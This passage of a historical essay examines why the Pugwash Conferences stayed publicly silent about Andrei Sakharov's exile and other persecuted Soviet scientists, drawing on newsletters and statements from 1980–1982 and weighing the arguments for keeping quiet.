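# Pugwash's reticence over Sakharov and other persecuted Soviet scientists

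## Pugwash, the Soviet Academy and the scientists who were punished

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs (Pugwash) are unofficial international meetings where scientists and policy specialists discuss nuclear weapons, disarmament and security. They began in 1957, and for much of the Cold War they were one of the few places where Western and Soviet scientists could talk about arms control outside official negotiations. In 1995 the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the Polish-born British physicist who helped found it and served as its secretary general until 1973.

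Over the same decades, the Soviet state jailed, exiled or dismissed scientists for their opinions, for human rights work or for wanting to leave the country. The most famous was Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and who spent almost seven years in exile in the city of Gorky. Critics, including Sakharov, accused Pugwash of keeping quiet about these colleagues to protect its access to Moscow. Much of the argument depends on who had the right to speak for Pugwash.

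### How Pugwash worked

On 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London a statement signed by eleven people, including Albert Einstein, which warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the human race and called on scientists to meet. Two years later, twenty-two scientists met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, where the businessman Cyrus Eaton hosted them and paid for the meeting. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes the network that grew out of this meeting as one that nobody could formally join. A scientist became a "Pugwashite" by attending a conference. Attendance was by invitation only, and being invited one year did not guarantee an invitation the next.

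Participants came as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves" in Rotblat's words, and agreed not to attribute anyone's remarks outside the room. Kraft and Sachse treat this claim of independence from governments as a myth, since arguments regularly followed bloc lines, but a useful one that helped bring scientists to the conferences and keep them coming. Pugwash's twentieth-anniversary conference, held in Munich in 1977, drew 223 participants from 47 countries.

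Pugwash had about thirty national groups by 1971. Each ran its own affairs, within limits, and sent the central organisation money and an annual report. A small central committee chose the conference venues, drew up the programmes and decided whom to invite. It began in December 1957 as a Continuing Committee of five, including the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, and had twelve members by 1967, when it was renamed the Executive Committee. A larger Council, which participants elect every five years, now formally governs Pugwash.

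Pugwash now reserves official statements for its Leadership or Council. The practice was already visible in the Soviet period. The Dagomys Declaration of September 1988, on the survival of civilisation, was issued in the Pugwash Council's name. An individual Pugwashite could sign a petition for a jailed colleague without committing anybody else, but a statement from Pugwash itself needed the agreement of a leadership that had included Soviet scientists from the start.

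Pugwash's habit of avoiding political disputes is older than the organisation. On 25 October 1956 Russell met Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and senior official of the Academy of Sciences of the USSR (the Soviet Academy), in the Welsh village of Chirk to discuss Russell's idea for a conference. Lüscher (2020), in *Party, Peers, Publicity*, quotes Topchiev's notes of the conversation. Russell told him that resolutions would have to be unanimous, so "disputed political questions" would stay off the agenda. Russell then asked what he thought of the uprising in Hungary, which had broken out two days earlier. Topchiev replied that he could hardly give a correct account because he had no Soviet newspapers to hand.

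Soviet participants came to Pugwash through the Soviet Academy, which answered to the Communist Party. Lüscher, whose archival work covers 1955 to 1960, found that the Party's Central Committee approved the delegates and that a KGB informant travelled with them as translator and aide. He also found that the Academy's Presidium issued written directives (twelve pages for the second conference) and received a report afterwards. Moscow could therefore close the channel without breaking with Pugwash, by sending no one to the next meeting.

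The same closeness to power also made the Soviet delegates worth talking to. Topchiev could put a proposal to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, while Rotblat was an outsider in London. Kraft and Sachse add that the committee's Western members were acutely aware that they needed their Soviet counterparts' goodwill, and that everyone involved saw the East–West connection as the project's most valuable asset.

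### Sakharov in Gorky

Sakharov, born in 1921, had spent two decades designing thermonuclear weapons and was a full member of the Soviet Academy. His early views on disarmament were close to Pugwash's, and Lüscher partly credits him with the unilateral halt to nuclear testing that Khrushchev announced in March 1958. In 1968 his essay on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom was published abroad, and the authorities took him off secret work. He then campaigned for political prisoners and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. His wife, Yelena Bonner, collected it because the government would not let him travel.

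The Soviet authorities banished Sakharov from Moscow over his opposition to the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In January 1980 he told Western reporters that the Olympic Committee should refuse to hold that summer's Games in Moscow unless Soviet troops withdrew. KGB officers stopped him on his way to work on 22 January, took him to the prosecutor's office and flew him the same day to Gorky (now Nizhny Novgorod), an industrial city closed to foreigners. The decrees that banished him and stripped him of his state awards are dated 8 January. Sakharov.space's *Chapter 6. In Exile*, an online history illustrated from the Sakharov Archive, stresses that no one charged him with anything. There was no trial, so he had no judgment to appeal, and his exile had no fixed term.

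He lived with Bonner in a ground-floor flat with no telephone and a policeman at the door around the clock. The KGB bugged every room, jammed foreign radio, searched the flat when the couple were out and took away manuscripts. Sakharov could walk about the city, but officers followed him. The authorities controlled his post selectively, confiscating letters but letting scientific literature through. In 1983, a newspaper attack on him under the names of four Soviet academicians provoked some 2,500 hostile letters, which reached him promptly.

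Sakharov continued some scientific work in Gorky. Seventeen colleagues from the theoretical department of his Moscow institute made a total of 23 visits, and he wrote six papers on particle physics and cosmology. The Soviet Academy never expelled him. This left Western scientists in an odd position, because he was still formally a member of the body that sent delegates to Pugwash.

Bonner was Sakharov's link to the outside world. She made more than a hundred trips to Moscow with his articles and statements, until the police detained her at Gorky airport on 2 May 1984. That August a court convicted her of spreading fabrications that defamed the Soviet state and sentenced her to five years' exile, also in Gorky. After that, reliable news of the couple almost stopped.

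Sakharov's only remaining means of protest was the hunger strike, which he never used to demand his own release. In late 1981 he and Bonner fasted for 17 days until the authorities let his stepson's fiancée emigrate. From May 1984 he fasted repeatedly for Bonner's right to have medical treatment abroad. Hospital staff force-fed him and, according to Sakharov.space, at one stage choked him until he opened his mouth. By the summer of 1985 he had lost about 20 kilograms. The government gave way that October, and Bonner had heart surgery in the United States in January 1986. On the night of 15 December 1986 electricians installed a telephone line in Sakharov's flat. Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader since the previous year, called the next day to tell him he could go home. Sakharov reached Moscow a week later.

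Sakharov wrote in 1980 that his daily life was much better than that of his friends in camps and prisons. Some of those friends were also scientists, and two of them were there because of a diplomatic document.

### The Helsinki Final Act and its monitors

On 1 August 1975 thirty-five states, including the Soviet Union, the United States and nearly every country in Europe, signed the Helsinki Final Act. Moscow mainly wanted the undertaking to respect Europe's post-war borders, and accepted many other commitments in return. The seventh of the Act's ten guiding principles commits the signatories to respect human rights, including freedom of thought and conscience. Other chapters commit them to reunite families, ease travel and widen contacts among scientists. The Act is not a treaty and no court could enforce it. Soviet officials could also answer complaints by citing its sixth principle, against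 intervention in internal affairs.

Even so, the Final Act gave outsiders a stronger basis for appeals. The Soviet Union had already ratified a United Nations covenant on civil and political rights, but the Act put those rights beside security commitments that the Soviet government prized, Soviet newspapers printed the full text, and the signatories agreed to meet again to review how they had carried it out. A physicist in London or Boston who wrote about a jailed colleague could now quote a promise signed by Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. The Act also made it harder to argue that human rights had no place in discussions of security, since the governments had just put both in one document.

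Yuri Orlov, a high-energy physicist, took the promise literally. He had already lost his post at a Moscow institute. *Yuri Orlov* (1997), a short biography from the Committee of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigned for him, describes the dismissal as retaliation for his part in founding a Moscow chapter of Amnesty International in 1973. In 1976 he helped found and chaired the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected evidence of Soviet breaches of the Act and passed it to the signatory governments. The police arrested him in February 1977 and held him incommunicado for fifteen months. A court then convicted him of "anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda" and gave him the maximum sentence of seven years' hard labour and five years' internal exile. He spent nearly half the camp term in punishment cells and solitary confinement. The authorities let him go to the United States in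 1986, after about two and a half years of exile in Siberia.

Anatoly Shcharansky, a young mathematician and computer specialist, belonged to the same group. The authorities had refused his 1973 application to emigrate to Israel. Because he spoke English, he became the go-between for Jewish activists and Western correspondents. The police arrested him in March 1977, and in July 1978 a court convicted him of anti-Soviet agitation and of treason, claiming that he had spied for the United States. President Jimmy Carter publicly denied that Shcharansky had ever worked for American intelligence. The court sentenced him to thirteen years in prison and labour camp. He served nearly nine before his release in an East–West prisoner exchange in Berlin in February 1986.

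### The refuseniks

Shcharansky was also a refusenik, a Soviet citizen whom the authorities had refused permission to emigrate. Applying often ended a scientist's career. Institutes dismissed or demoted applicants, who also lost access to libraries and laboratories. Officials could cite past access to secrets to refuse them year after year, and in that time they lost their competence as researchers.

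The refuseniks responded by organising their own scientific seminars. From 1972 a group of them met regularly in a Moscow flat to present papers to one another and to visiting foreign scientists. Similar seminars followed elsewhere. When the organisers tried to hold an international session in the summer of 1974, the police detained them beforehand. The Moscow seminar changed leaders as its founders emigrated, and by the late 1970s it was led by Viktor Brailovsky, a computer scientist who had been waiting for an exit visa since 1972. The police arrested him in November 1980, ten months after Sakharov's removal to Gorky. In June 1981 a court sentenced him to five years' internal exile for defaming the Soviet state, the same offence for which another court later convicted Bonner. He served his exile in Kazakhstan and emigrated in 1987.

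Shcharansky and Brailovsky wanted to leave the Soviet Union, so outsiders could ask for exit visas, which would have settled their cases. Orlov and Sakharov were demanding that the Soviet Union change how it treated its citizens, and a visa would not have met that demand.

### What colleagues abroad could do

Quiet diplomacy came naturally to Pugwash. A Western scientist with Soviet contacts could write privately to an official, or take an Academician aside at a conference dinner, and keep the matter out of the newspapers. Such efforts are hard to verify because, as Kraft and Sachse note, Pugwash's leaders preferred to handle sensitive business by telephone or face to face and were wary of putting it on paper. The absence of a written appeal for a prisoner therefore does not prove that nobody made one.

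The opposite approach was linkage, which made progress or cooperation in one field depend on conduct in another. A government could hold back an arms agreement until Moscow freed a dissident. Scientists could refuse to make visits, work on joint projects or attend conferences.

Three positions on Pugwash came out of this. The first was to keep quiet in public, because preventing nuclear war came first and private appeals might help the prisoners more than speeches. The second was to keep meeting the Soviet delegates but name the prisoners, both to the delegates directly and in Pugwash's statements. The third was to withhold cooperation until the Soviet authorities freed particular colleagues, as thousands of scientists pledged to do in the moratoriums of the late 1970s and 1980s.

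## What Pugwash said in public and what it left out

Testing the charge of silence means first deciding which statements count as Pugwash's own. Martin Kaplan, the organisation's director-general, edited its quarterly newsletter, where he printed a notice that conference reports gave only the participants' views. Official statements came only occasionally, from the Council or the Executive Committee. They are the obvious place to look for a protest, but Kaplan's editorials and the conference reports also matter because their writers had more freedom. The evidence is fullest from January 1980, when the KGB seized Sakharov, to October 1981, and much thinner before and after.

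### The academicians' letter of 1973

The first big press campaign against Sakharov came in the summer of 1973, after he warned foreign correspondents against détente on Soviet terms. On 29 August *Pravda* printed a letter in which forty members of the Soviet Academy accused him of discrediting Soviet policy and serving hostile propaganda.

Some of the forty were involved in Pugwash. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn had sat on the original Continuing Committee. Moisei Markov, a theoretical physicist, chaired the Soviet Pugwash Committee and still attended Pugwash workshops in Geneva in 1980 and 1981. Oleg Reutov, a chemist, attended the Banff conference in 1981. Their signatures are weak evidence of their private views, since the Party could punish an academician for refusing to sign. But a Western scientist who brought up Sakharov at a Pugwash meeting might well have been speaking to a man who had denounced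 Sakharov in print.

Pugwash held a conference at Aulanko, in Finland, within days of the letter. The list of signatories does not show what Pugwash's officers said there or whether they responded to the campaign later. Proving that Pugwash was silent in 1973 would require that year's conference papers and newsletters.

### The spring of 1980

Nobody could fairly expect Pugwash's January 1980 newsletter to mention Sakharov. Its main news was a Geneva workshop on nuclear forces in Europe on 19 and 20 January, with Executive Committee meetings just before and after it. Police seized Sakharov on the afternoon of 22 January, two days after the workshop ended, according to *Sakharov in exile, January-April 1980* (1980), an account in the underground Soviet human rights bulletin Chronicle of Current Events.

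The January issue is more useful for showing what Pugwash did when something alarmed it. In late 1979 NATO was preparing to station new American missiles in Western Europe. Kaplan's office in Geneva sent national groups factual material and analyses to use with politicians, the press and the public, and encouraged members to take whatever action they thought best. The western European groups called on both alliances to stop modernising these weapons and start negotiating. When the Netherlands and Belgium hesitated over accepting the missiles, Kaplan suggested that Pugwash might deserve some of the credit. He called this kind of political initiative perhaps the organisation's most important dimension. So Pugwash had no general rule against public controversy, and it knew how to organise a campaign.

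By April, Pugwash's officers had had almost three months to respond to Sakharov's exile. The Federation of American Scientists had already responded in March with *FAS Adopts Sakharov* (1980), which urged American scientists to consider announcing, as individuals, that they would refuse scientific exchange with the Soviet Union until he regained his political rights.

Pugwash's 28-page April newsletter does not name Sakharov or any other persecuted scientist. It does include the estimated cost of an international monitoring satellite, an old speech by Earl Mountbatten against nuclear weapons and a review of a book on feeding Africa. The Executive Committee had met that month, and Kaplan reported on its planning for the summer conference.

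One exchange in the issue shows that a member could get a politically awkward question answered. E. E. Galal, an Egyptian participant, asked the committee to take up a suspected South African nuclear test. The committee passed the matter to the American physicist Bernard Feld and Joseph Rotblat, who published a page explaining why the evidence was inconclusive. Kaplan printed no similar request about Sakharov, if anyone made one.

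Galal was also the only contributor to mention human rights, though not in connection with the treatment of dissidents in Moscow. He proposed zones in the Third World where the great powers would agree not to interfere, and the last of his six conditions was that governments in those zones should respect the United Nations Charter and human rights agreements.

Pugwash handled Afghanistan similarly. Sakharov had lost his liberty for opposing the Soviet invasion, which had also helped to wreck the arms talks that Pugwash wanted to save. At a second Geneva workshop, from 11 to 13 April, participants discussed what had set back détente, and their report referred to "events in South-West Asia". Galal did name Afghanistan in his paper, but he gave the Soviet and Western accounts of the invasion without choosing between them. The omission of Sakharov looks like part of a wider reluctance to criticise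 Soviet conduct in print rather than indifference to him in particular.

Rotblat's tribute to Dorothy Hodgkin, the Nobel-winning chemist who was Pugwash's president, makes uncomfortable reading next to this. In it, he regretted how few scientists had "the courage to stick out their necks and speak out against iniquities".

The April 1980 issue contains no protest, but it is only one issue and cannot show what Pugwash said over the whole year. The Council met again that August, around the annual conference at Breukelen, in the Netherlands, and could have protested then, which would considerably change this account. The online copy of the Breukelen proceedings allows only word searches. The following year, however, Kaplan reported to the Banff conference on everything Pugwash had done since Breukelen. He covered seven workshops and symposia, a peace prize, student recruitment and money troubles,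 and recorded no appeal on anyone's behalf.

### Banff, August 1981

The thirty-first Pugwash Conference met at Banff, Canada, from 28 August to 2 September 1981. Its 133 participants came from 40 countries and included nine from the Soviet Union. Sakharov had by then been in Gorky for nineteen months. In June, a Moscow court had sentenced Viktor Brailovsky, who led the refuseniks' seminar.

The conference did discuss human rights. Pugwash's October 1981 newsletter contains both the report of the working group on international security and the statement the Council drew from the reports, so readers can compare the two.

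The working group said the importance of fully implementing the United Nations human rights covenants and the relevant clauses of the Helsinki Final Act was "undeniable". Its members wanted governments to respect the accepted principles entirely, even if this sometimes caused problems in international negotiations. They wrote that human rights "require continuous attention", and then that the right to survive in the face of nuclear war was "the overriding priority today".

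The Council kept the working group's references to the covenants and the Final Act, and described their full implementation as an important part of making the world more secure. It dropped the remark about problems in negotiations and the call for continuous attention. It made the last sentence shorter and firmer: "The right to survive is the overriding priority." The Council also wrote that negotiators must see the principles of human rights "repeated", probably a misprint for the working group's "respected".

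With this statement, the Council put on record that the human rights clauses of the Final Act had a bearing on security, although Soviet officials preferred to treat human rights as an internal affair. A participant who wanted to raise Yuri Orlov's imprisonment at a later meeting could have quoted it. But the Council named no prisoner and no offending government. A Soviet delegate could accept every word, because his government had signed the Final Act and claimed to be honouring it. The Council also treated the Act's military confidence-building measures as more pressing, calling their extension "an urgent necessity" a few lines later.

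Pugwash chose general language partly because of how it now drafted its texts. Kaplan had explained in the July 1981 Pugwash newsletter that recent workshops no longer tried to produce a statement all the participants could accept, which he called time-consuming and often sterile. The Executive Committee, or the Council at conferences, mostly wrote the agreed texts. Fewer people had to approve the wording, but they were the officers most responsible for keeping the Soviet side involved in Pugwash.

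Elsewhere in its Banff statements, the Council did criticise a government by name. It deplored Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor nearly three months earlier, "whatever Israel's perception of a threat to its security". In her closing speech, Hodgkin, who was Pugwash's president but was speaking for herself, criticised the United States for vetoing a United Nations condemnation of South Africa's invasion of Angola. She also praised the Soviet Union's "very strong peace movement", with branches in all fifteen republics, but did not mention Soviet citizens whom the state had punished for independent views on peace and security.

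Kaplan came closest to alluding to the persecuted Soviet scientists. In his report he welcomed the scientists "of East and West, North and South" who were speaking out against their governments' positions, "often at great personal cost". In 1981 many of his listeners would have thought of Sakharov. But Kaplan named no one, and the encouraging examples he then listed were Western-based peace campaigns and a new international association of physicians against nuclear war.

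He also listed the questions that Pugwash had to settle at its next conference, in Warsaw: whether to become more public, whether to keep working on the problems of poor countries, which subjects to spend its limited money on, how to recruit good young scientists, and how to run itself better. He did not include the question of what Pugwash owed to persecuted colleagues.

Another group at Banff, which was discussing conventional war, touched on the subject indirectly. It recommended that governments and scientists respect the universality of science and avoid any restriction on scientific cooperation. That would apply equally to a Soviet institute that shut a refusenik out of his laboratory and to the American scientists who were refusing to visit Moscow on his behalf, and the group did not say which it had in mind.

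### Two men without visas

Pugwash's strongest protest at Banff was on behalf of two Soviet citizens, neither of them a dissident, whom Canada had refused visas on security grounds.

Vladimir Pavlichenko was the organising secretary of the Soviet Pugwash Committee and worked for the Presidium of the Soviet Academy. He had attended the first Pugwash meeting, in Nova Scotia in 1957, and had taken part in the negotiations on SALT II, the unratified treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons. Vladimir Ustinov, a historian of science who specialised in disarmament, was new to Pugwash. The Council said it knew nothing of the security grounds and would not in any case accept such grounds as a valid reason for excluding people. It had found Pavlichenko "very useful in our private and unofficial discussions over many years".

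Lüscher found that a KGB informant travelled with the early Soviet delegations, so Canada's suspicions may have been more justified than the Council acknowledged. Still, the Council had to judge by what Canada had told it, which was very little.

Hodgkin and the Council acted quickly and tried hard to get the decision reversed. When they failed, the Council debated at length whether to hold the conference at all, then issued a public protest on the opening day and cabled its regrets to both men. In the protest, the Council named the men, gave their posts, and described the refusals as the first in the history of the conferences and a breach of an essential principle, that "people should be able to meet who hold different opinions". In his editorial, Kaplan wrote that with more notice the Council would very likely have cancelled the conference. By then most of the participants were already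 in Banff.

Pugwash was evidently willing to embarrass a host government that supported it. Canada was helping to pay for the meeting, and Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau had sent an opening message.

National groups kept raising the matter. Pugwash's January 1982 newsletter carried the Dutch group's protest. In the April issue, Kaplan wrote of "strong repercussions" and printed a report from the French group. The Council had discussed the matter again in February, at a meeting in Ajaccio, Corsica, and prepared another statement. Three newsletters in a row had now mentioned the two missed trips to Canada. Pavlichenko had attended a Pugwash workshop in Geneva only three months before Banff, so the refusal had hardly cut him off from his Western colleagues.

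The contrast with Sakharov is stark, but there is a reasonable defence of it. A visa refusal interfered directly with Pugwash's work. If host governments could choose which invited guests to admit, East–West conferences would soon become impossible, and Kaplan noted that several international scientific organisations would cancel a meeting over such a refusal. Sakharov's exile broke no promise Moscow had made to Pugwash as a host. On this view, the Council in 1981 was doing its job of protecting its meetings and was not judging which of the three men had suffered more.

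That explains why the Council protested to Canada, but it does less to explain why the Council made no comparable protest to Moscow, because the principle it invoked covered much more than visas. Sakharov, whom the police prevented from leaving Gorky or receiving foreign visitors, also could not meet people who held different opinions. The affair also rules out some of the simpler explanations for Pugwash's reticence, since it shows that the Council could name individuals, criticise a government and risk a conference over the treatment of a colleague. However, Canada was very unlikely to retaliate by keeping its own scientists at home, whereas the Soviet government could refuse to send a delegation to the next meeting.

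None of the official statements in the newsletters of January 1980, April 1980 and October 1981 names a Soviet prisoner. The Dutch and French protests show that national groups could speak up for a Soviet colleague without waiting for the Council, and that Kaplan would print what they wrote, but not whether any group did so for Sakharov. Individual Pugwashites could also protest through bodies such as the Federation of American Scientists, and a Pugwash newsletter would be the wrong place to look for those protests.

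### Warsaw under martial law

Pugwash had provisionally chosen Warsaw for its 1982 conference by April 1980, before the Solidarity trade union existed. Poland's military leader, Wojciech Jaruzelski, imposed martial law in December 1981, and his government interned thousands of Solidarity's supporters. Pugwash still held the conference in Warsaw, where it opened on 26 August 1982 and marked the organisation's twenty-fifth anniversary. The chairman of the Pugwash Council, Maciej Nałęcz, was a Warsaw academician.

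The Council seems to have cared more about whether the people it invited could enter the host country than about how the host government treated its own citizens. Two refused visas would probably have been enough to cancel the Banff meeting if the news had come earlier, but the Warsaw meeting went ahead after eight months of martial law. A conference organiser can defend that rule, since few countries would pass a stricter one and Pugwash needed to meet on both sides. But the rule did not cover persecuted scientists, because their own governments made sure they never arrived at a foreign border with an invitation.

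The main public product of the conference was a declaration on the dangers of nuclear war, which Pugwash issued together with Nobel laureates. It built on the appeal that Russell and Einstein had made in 1955. Bogumił Sujka, Poland's ambassador to the disarmament talks in Geneva, counted 97 laureates in his covering note, the Committee on Disarmament's *Letter dated 8 September 1982 from the Permanent Representative* (1982), but the declaration's heading in the French version (Sujka, 1982) gives 96.

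Within about a week of the conference, Sujka asked the Committee on Disarmament, the main international forum for arms negotiations, to circulate the text as an official document. This was excellent publicity for the organisers. It also allowed a government that had locked up its critics to present distinguished scientists as guests who had chosen Warsaw to speak about peace.

People inside and outside Pugwash noticed the problem. In a Pugwash letter of 24 September 1982, Kaplan told the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson that the Warsaw conference had been "a bruising but necessary affair". He was angry about an article by the *New York Times* columnist Flora Lewis, which he called malicious and attributed partly to personal pique. His letter gives only one side of the quarrel, and he was the official with the most reason to defend the meeting. It does show that the meeting did Pugwash some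 harm and that Kaplan thought it was still worth holding.

The worst years for Sakharov, 1984 and 1985, came afterwards. The proper evidence for what Pugwash said then is its newsletters and Council statements from 1983 to 1986, since its behaviour in 1980 and 1981 supports only a guess. By July 1987, when Kaplan published Pugwash's thirtieth-anniversary newsletter, Sakharov was back in Moscow and no longer needed an appeal for his release.

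### The private channel

Pugwash's defenders could respond by pointing to quiet diplomacy. If its officers were pleading for prisoners in private, one would expect the newsletter to omit their cases.

Pugwash had contacts with senior Soviet officials. On 30 June 1980, five months after Sakharov's exile, Kaplan wrote to Viktor Issraelyan, the Soviet ambassador to the Committee on Disarmament. Following up an earlier conversation, he proposed that scientists meet under Pugwash auspices in or near Geneva to discuss biological weapons. In another letter from the period, Kaplan described urging Vadim Zagladin, a senior official of the Communist Party's Central Committee, to have someone in high authority declare that the Soviet Union had made no nerve gas for a decade and did not intend to make any. He found Zagladin pleasant, tough and attentive, and hoped for "some reaction".

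So Pugwash's director-general could put a specific and delicate request to a man close to the top of the Soviet system. He could have raised Sakharov's case in the same way, and a refusal would have done him little public harm. It is unclear whether he did. Both letters survive among the papers of Meselson, who worked on chemical and biological weapons, so one would expect his correspondence with Kaplan to be mostly about those weapons and rarely about prisoners. Kaplan's own files, or those of Rotblat and Hodgkin, would be a better place to look. The Soviet Academy's files would be too, since somebody in Moscow had to write a report whenever a foreigner raised an awkward name.

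## The case for keeping quiet

Pugwash's officers did not directly defend their silence about Sakharov in the newsletters of 1980 and 1981, but they did debate what Pugwash was for. In May 1981, three months before Banff, thirty Pugwashites met at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, to discuss the organisation's future, and Kaplan printed their papers in Pugwash's July 1981 newsletter. The participants argued mostly about publicity, recruitment and the problems of poor countries. No paper names Sakharov, and the only mention of Soviet dissidents is in a remark by Rotblat about an American boycott.

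The case for reticence therefore has to come from what these people wrote on related subjects and what Rotblat remembered later. There are five arguments: preventing nuclear war comes first; Pugwash works best with one purpose; public criticism would drive the Soviet side away; such criticism would endanger Soviet colleagues; and private appeals achieve more.

### Survival first

The Rehovot participants agreed that avoiding nuclear war should remain Pugwash's main concern. Their report gives three reasons: such a war would be terrible for rich and poor countries alike, fear of it ought to move everyone, and many other organisations were already working on development. Bernard Feld, who chaired the Executive Committee, called preventing conflicts that might draw in the nuclear powers the "major (but not necessarily the exclusive)" concern.

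Kaplan had concluded in Pugwash's January 1980 newsletter, as the West reacted to the invasion of Afghanistan, that keeping channels open was "a primary task". He wrote that scientists should stay coolly focused on the essential issues and not let the "hot emotionalism" of the public, the press and some politicians blur their vision.

In Sakharov's case, the argument is that a nuclear war would kill the prisoners along with everyone else, so preventing one matters more than freeing any of them. On this view, Pugwash makes war a little less likely by keeping the two sides talking, and it should not protest publicly because that would put the talks at risk.

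One Rehovot author, the Nigerian physicist Samuel Okoye, rejected even the starting point of the case for keeping quiet. He thought that nuclear war mainly frightened people with comfortable lives to lose, and quoted an Igbo proverb that a man already on the ground need not fear a fall. Okoye was writing about poverty, but his point might also apply to a prisoner in a punishment cell.

Most critics of Pugwash could accept that survival comes first and still ask why a protest would endanger it. Ranking one good above another doesn't show that a committee has to choose between them. None of the essays explains how a paragraph about Sakharov would have made war more likely. The effect would have to be indirect: Moscow takes offence and keeps its delegates at home, a useful idea never reaches a Soviet minister, and an arms agreement fails as a result.

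A defender could answer that with civilisation at stake, even a tiny extra risk outweighs one man's exile. Francesco Calogero, a theoretical physicist in Rome who later became Pugwash's secretary general, made this harder to argue when he wrote that working through Pugwash multiplied its members' influence on world affairs but left it "marginal, perhaps negligible". A small effect on an enormous danger may still be worth protecting, but silence might carry small risks of its own. In her closing speech at Banff, printed in Pugwash's October 1981 newsletter, Hodgkin cited an American poll in which large majorities expected the Soviet Union to break its agreements. She blamed this distrust for holding up disarmament, and wanted many more Soviet and American citizens to meet and work together. Yet Moscow had jailed Orlov for monitoring an agreement it had signed, so anyone who wanted Americans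 to trust Soviet promises had good reason to object to his imprisonment.

Calogero and Rotblat made a narrower argument in a workshop paper printed in Pugwash's April 1980 newsletter. They wrote that a workable arms agreement must benefit all parties, so a government that abandons the search for one because of "extraneous international developments" implies that only the other side stood to gain. This is a strong argument against linkage, since refusing a good treaty to punish Moscow would also leave the West less safe, but it gives no reason to avoid a statement that condemns Sakharov's exile and asks for the talks to continue.

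### One purpose

Shalheveth Freier of the Weizmann Institute complained at Rehovot that Pugwash had taken on too many subjects and too many kinds of people. He wanted a smaller, more selective body focused on preventing nuclear war. His colleague Uzi Smilansky wanted to limit Pugwash to difficult problems on which it had something new to offer. At Banff, Kaplan developed this thinking into a test for choosing work, asking whether Pugwash would be doing something towards averting nuclear war that no other group could do as well. He thought its special strength was the trust that scientists on opposing sides had built up over many years.

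Pugwash has little money and a small staff. Other bodies, such as the Federation of American Scientists, already campaign for persecuted colleagues and can do it at least as well. A defender of reticence can argue that Pugwash should leave the prisoners to them and get on with arms control, which is a respectable division of labour.

Pugwash had not kept to one purpose, however. One of the six working groups at Banff dealt with energy and resources, and the Council then suggested a World Energy Organization and international agreements to steady oil prices. Freier could fairly reply that this was the drift he was complaining about, and that adding human rights would make it worse. But Feld was willing to accept other subjects if they were relevant to the causes of conflict, and the Council connected human rights with security at Banff.

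At least one member wanted to go further. The Dutch jurist Bert Röling ended an essay on weapons by saying that Pugwash should be active in human rights, among other fields, and that he hoped other papers would deal with human rights. None did at any length. The symposium's report does not mention human rights, even in its list of proposals that needed further discussion.

Vasily Emelyanov, who had headed the Soviet atomic energy authority, told the symposium that members of the Soviet Pugwash Committee also wanted the movement to concentrate on peace and disarmament. He finished with a long quotation from Brezhnev. This shows that keeping to a single purpose suited Moscow, but it does not make the argument for doing so wrong.

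Many groups could publish a protest about a prisoner, but very few could mention the prisoner's name to a Soviet academician who had known them for twenty years. By Kaplan's test, Pugwash was therefore poorly suited to running a campaign but unusually well suited to making private appeals. This division of labour justifies its public silence much better if its officers were in fact making such appeals.

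### Keeping the Soviet side in the room

Calogero gave the fullest explanation of why public statements were dangerous. Eminent scientists in some countries, but not in others, could criticise their governments abroad and still influence their policy. Pugwash worked by consensus and needed both groups to agree, so it would always risk looking biased, "by omission if not by commission". This would damage its prestige and eventually destroy the trust that held it together. He concluded that Pugwash should be very slow to take public stands, even when everybody in the room agreed.

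Calogero's argument is the most careful in the collection. He conceded to the critics that leaving things out could amount to bias, so he proposed that Pugwash show restraint towards every government. If it had done so, nobody could have inferred much from its silence about Sakharov, because it would also have said nothing about Israel or Canada.

But Pugwash did criticise both by name, and Kaplan encouraged members to act against NATO's missile plans. In a passage on the developing world, the Council at Banff even condemned military regimes that repressed "dissenting groups". Defenders would first reply that these were arms questions or, in Canada's case, Pugwash's own business, whereas Sakharov's exile was a domestic matter. But that doesn't explain why Pugwash was just as reluctant to criticise the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which was plainly a question of war and peace. The need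 for Soviet consent explains that reluctance better than a narrow remit does.

A better defence of Pugwash's reticence is that publicity worked in the West but not in the Soviet Union. Rotblat wrote in one of his Rehovot essays that Western governments would not limit the arms race unless public opinion forced them to. Brezhnev faced no such pressure from voters, so it made sense to speak publicly in the West and privately to Soviet officials. This was a sound tactic, but Pugwash could not use it and also claim to treat the two sides alike.

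None of the Rehovot authors predicts a Soviet walkout over human rights. Calogero warned of "the downfall of Pugwash" if it took public stands "time and again", which leaves room for an occasional one. The historians Kraft and Sachse write that the Western officers felt dependent on Soviet goodwill, but this does not show which remark would have lost it.

The Rehovot meeting suggests that some criticism was tolerable. Etienne Bauer, a French participant, asked in his paper whether the Brezhnev doctrine, under which a socialist country had to stay socialist, was a form of imperialism that led to armaments. He also asked whether it was normal for foreign armies to carry out Soviet policy in Africa. Kaplan printed this a few pages before Emelyanov's contribution, and Emelyanov still came to Banff in August. Bauer spoke only for himself, however, and a statement from the Council would have been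 more serious.

Rotblat's main concern was that contacts should survive a crisis. He recalled that an American–Soviet arms control group, an offshoot of Pugwash with closer ties to governments, ended abruptly when the Vietnam war became serious, while Pugwash's own talks on Vietnam went on. After the invasion of Afghanistan, many American scientific bodies suspended relations with the Soviet Union, and he thought Pugwash was perhaps the only group still keeping the debate going. He added that the Federation of American Scientists had exempted Pugwash from the boycott it advocated. If he was right, even people campaigning for Sakharov wanted the meetings to continue, though this did not mean they wanted Pugwash to keep quiet at them.

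Pugwash's officers had also refused a Soviet request before. Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, recalled that in 1960 Topchiev formally asked Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat thought the congress was a propaganda exercise and persuaded the committee to refuse. Afterwards Topchiev took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal, because he too wanted Pugwash to keep its credibility in the West. Declining an invitation is much milder than denouncing Sakharov's exile, but the episode shows that a senior Soviet participant could see the value of Pugwash appearing independent of Moscow.

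### The Soviet participants

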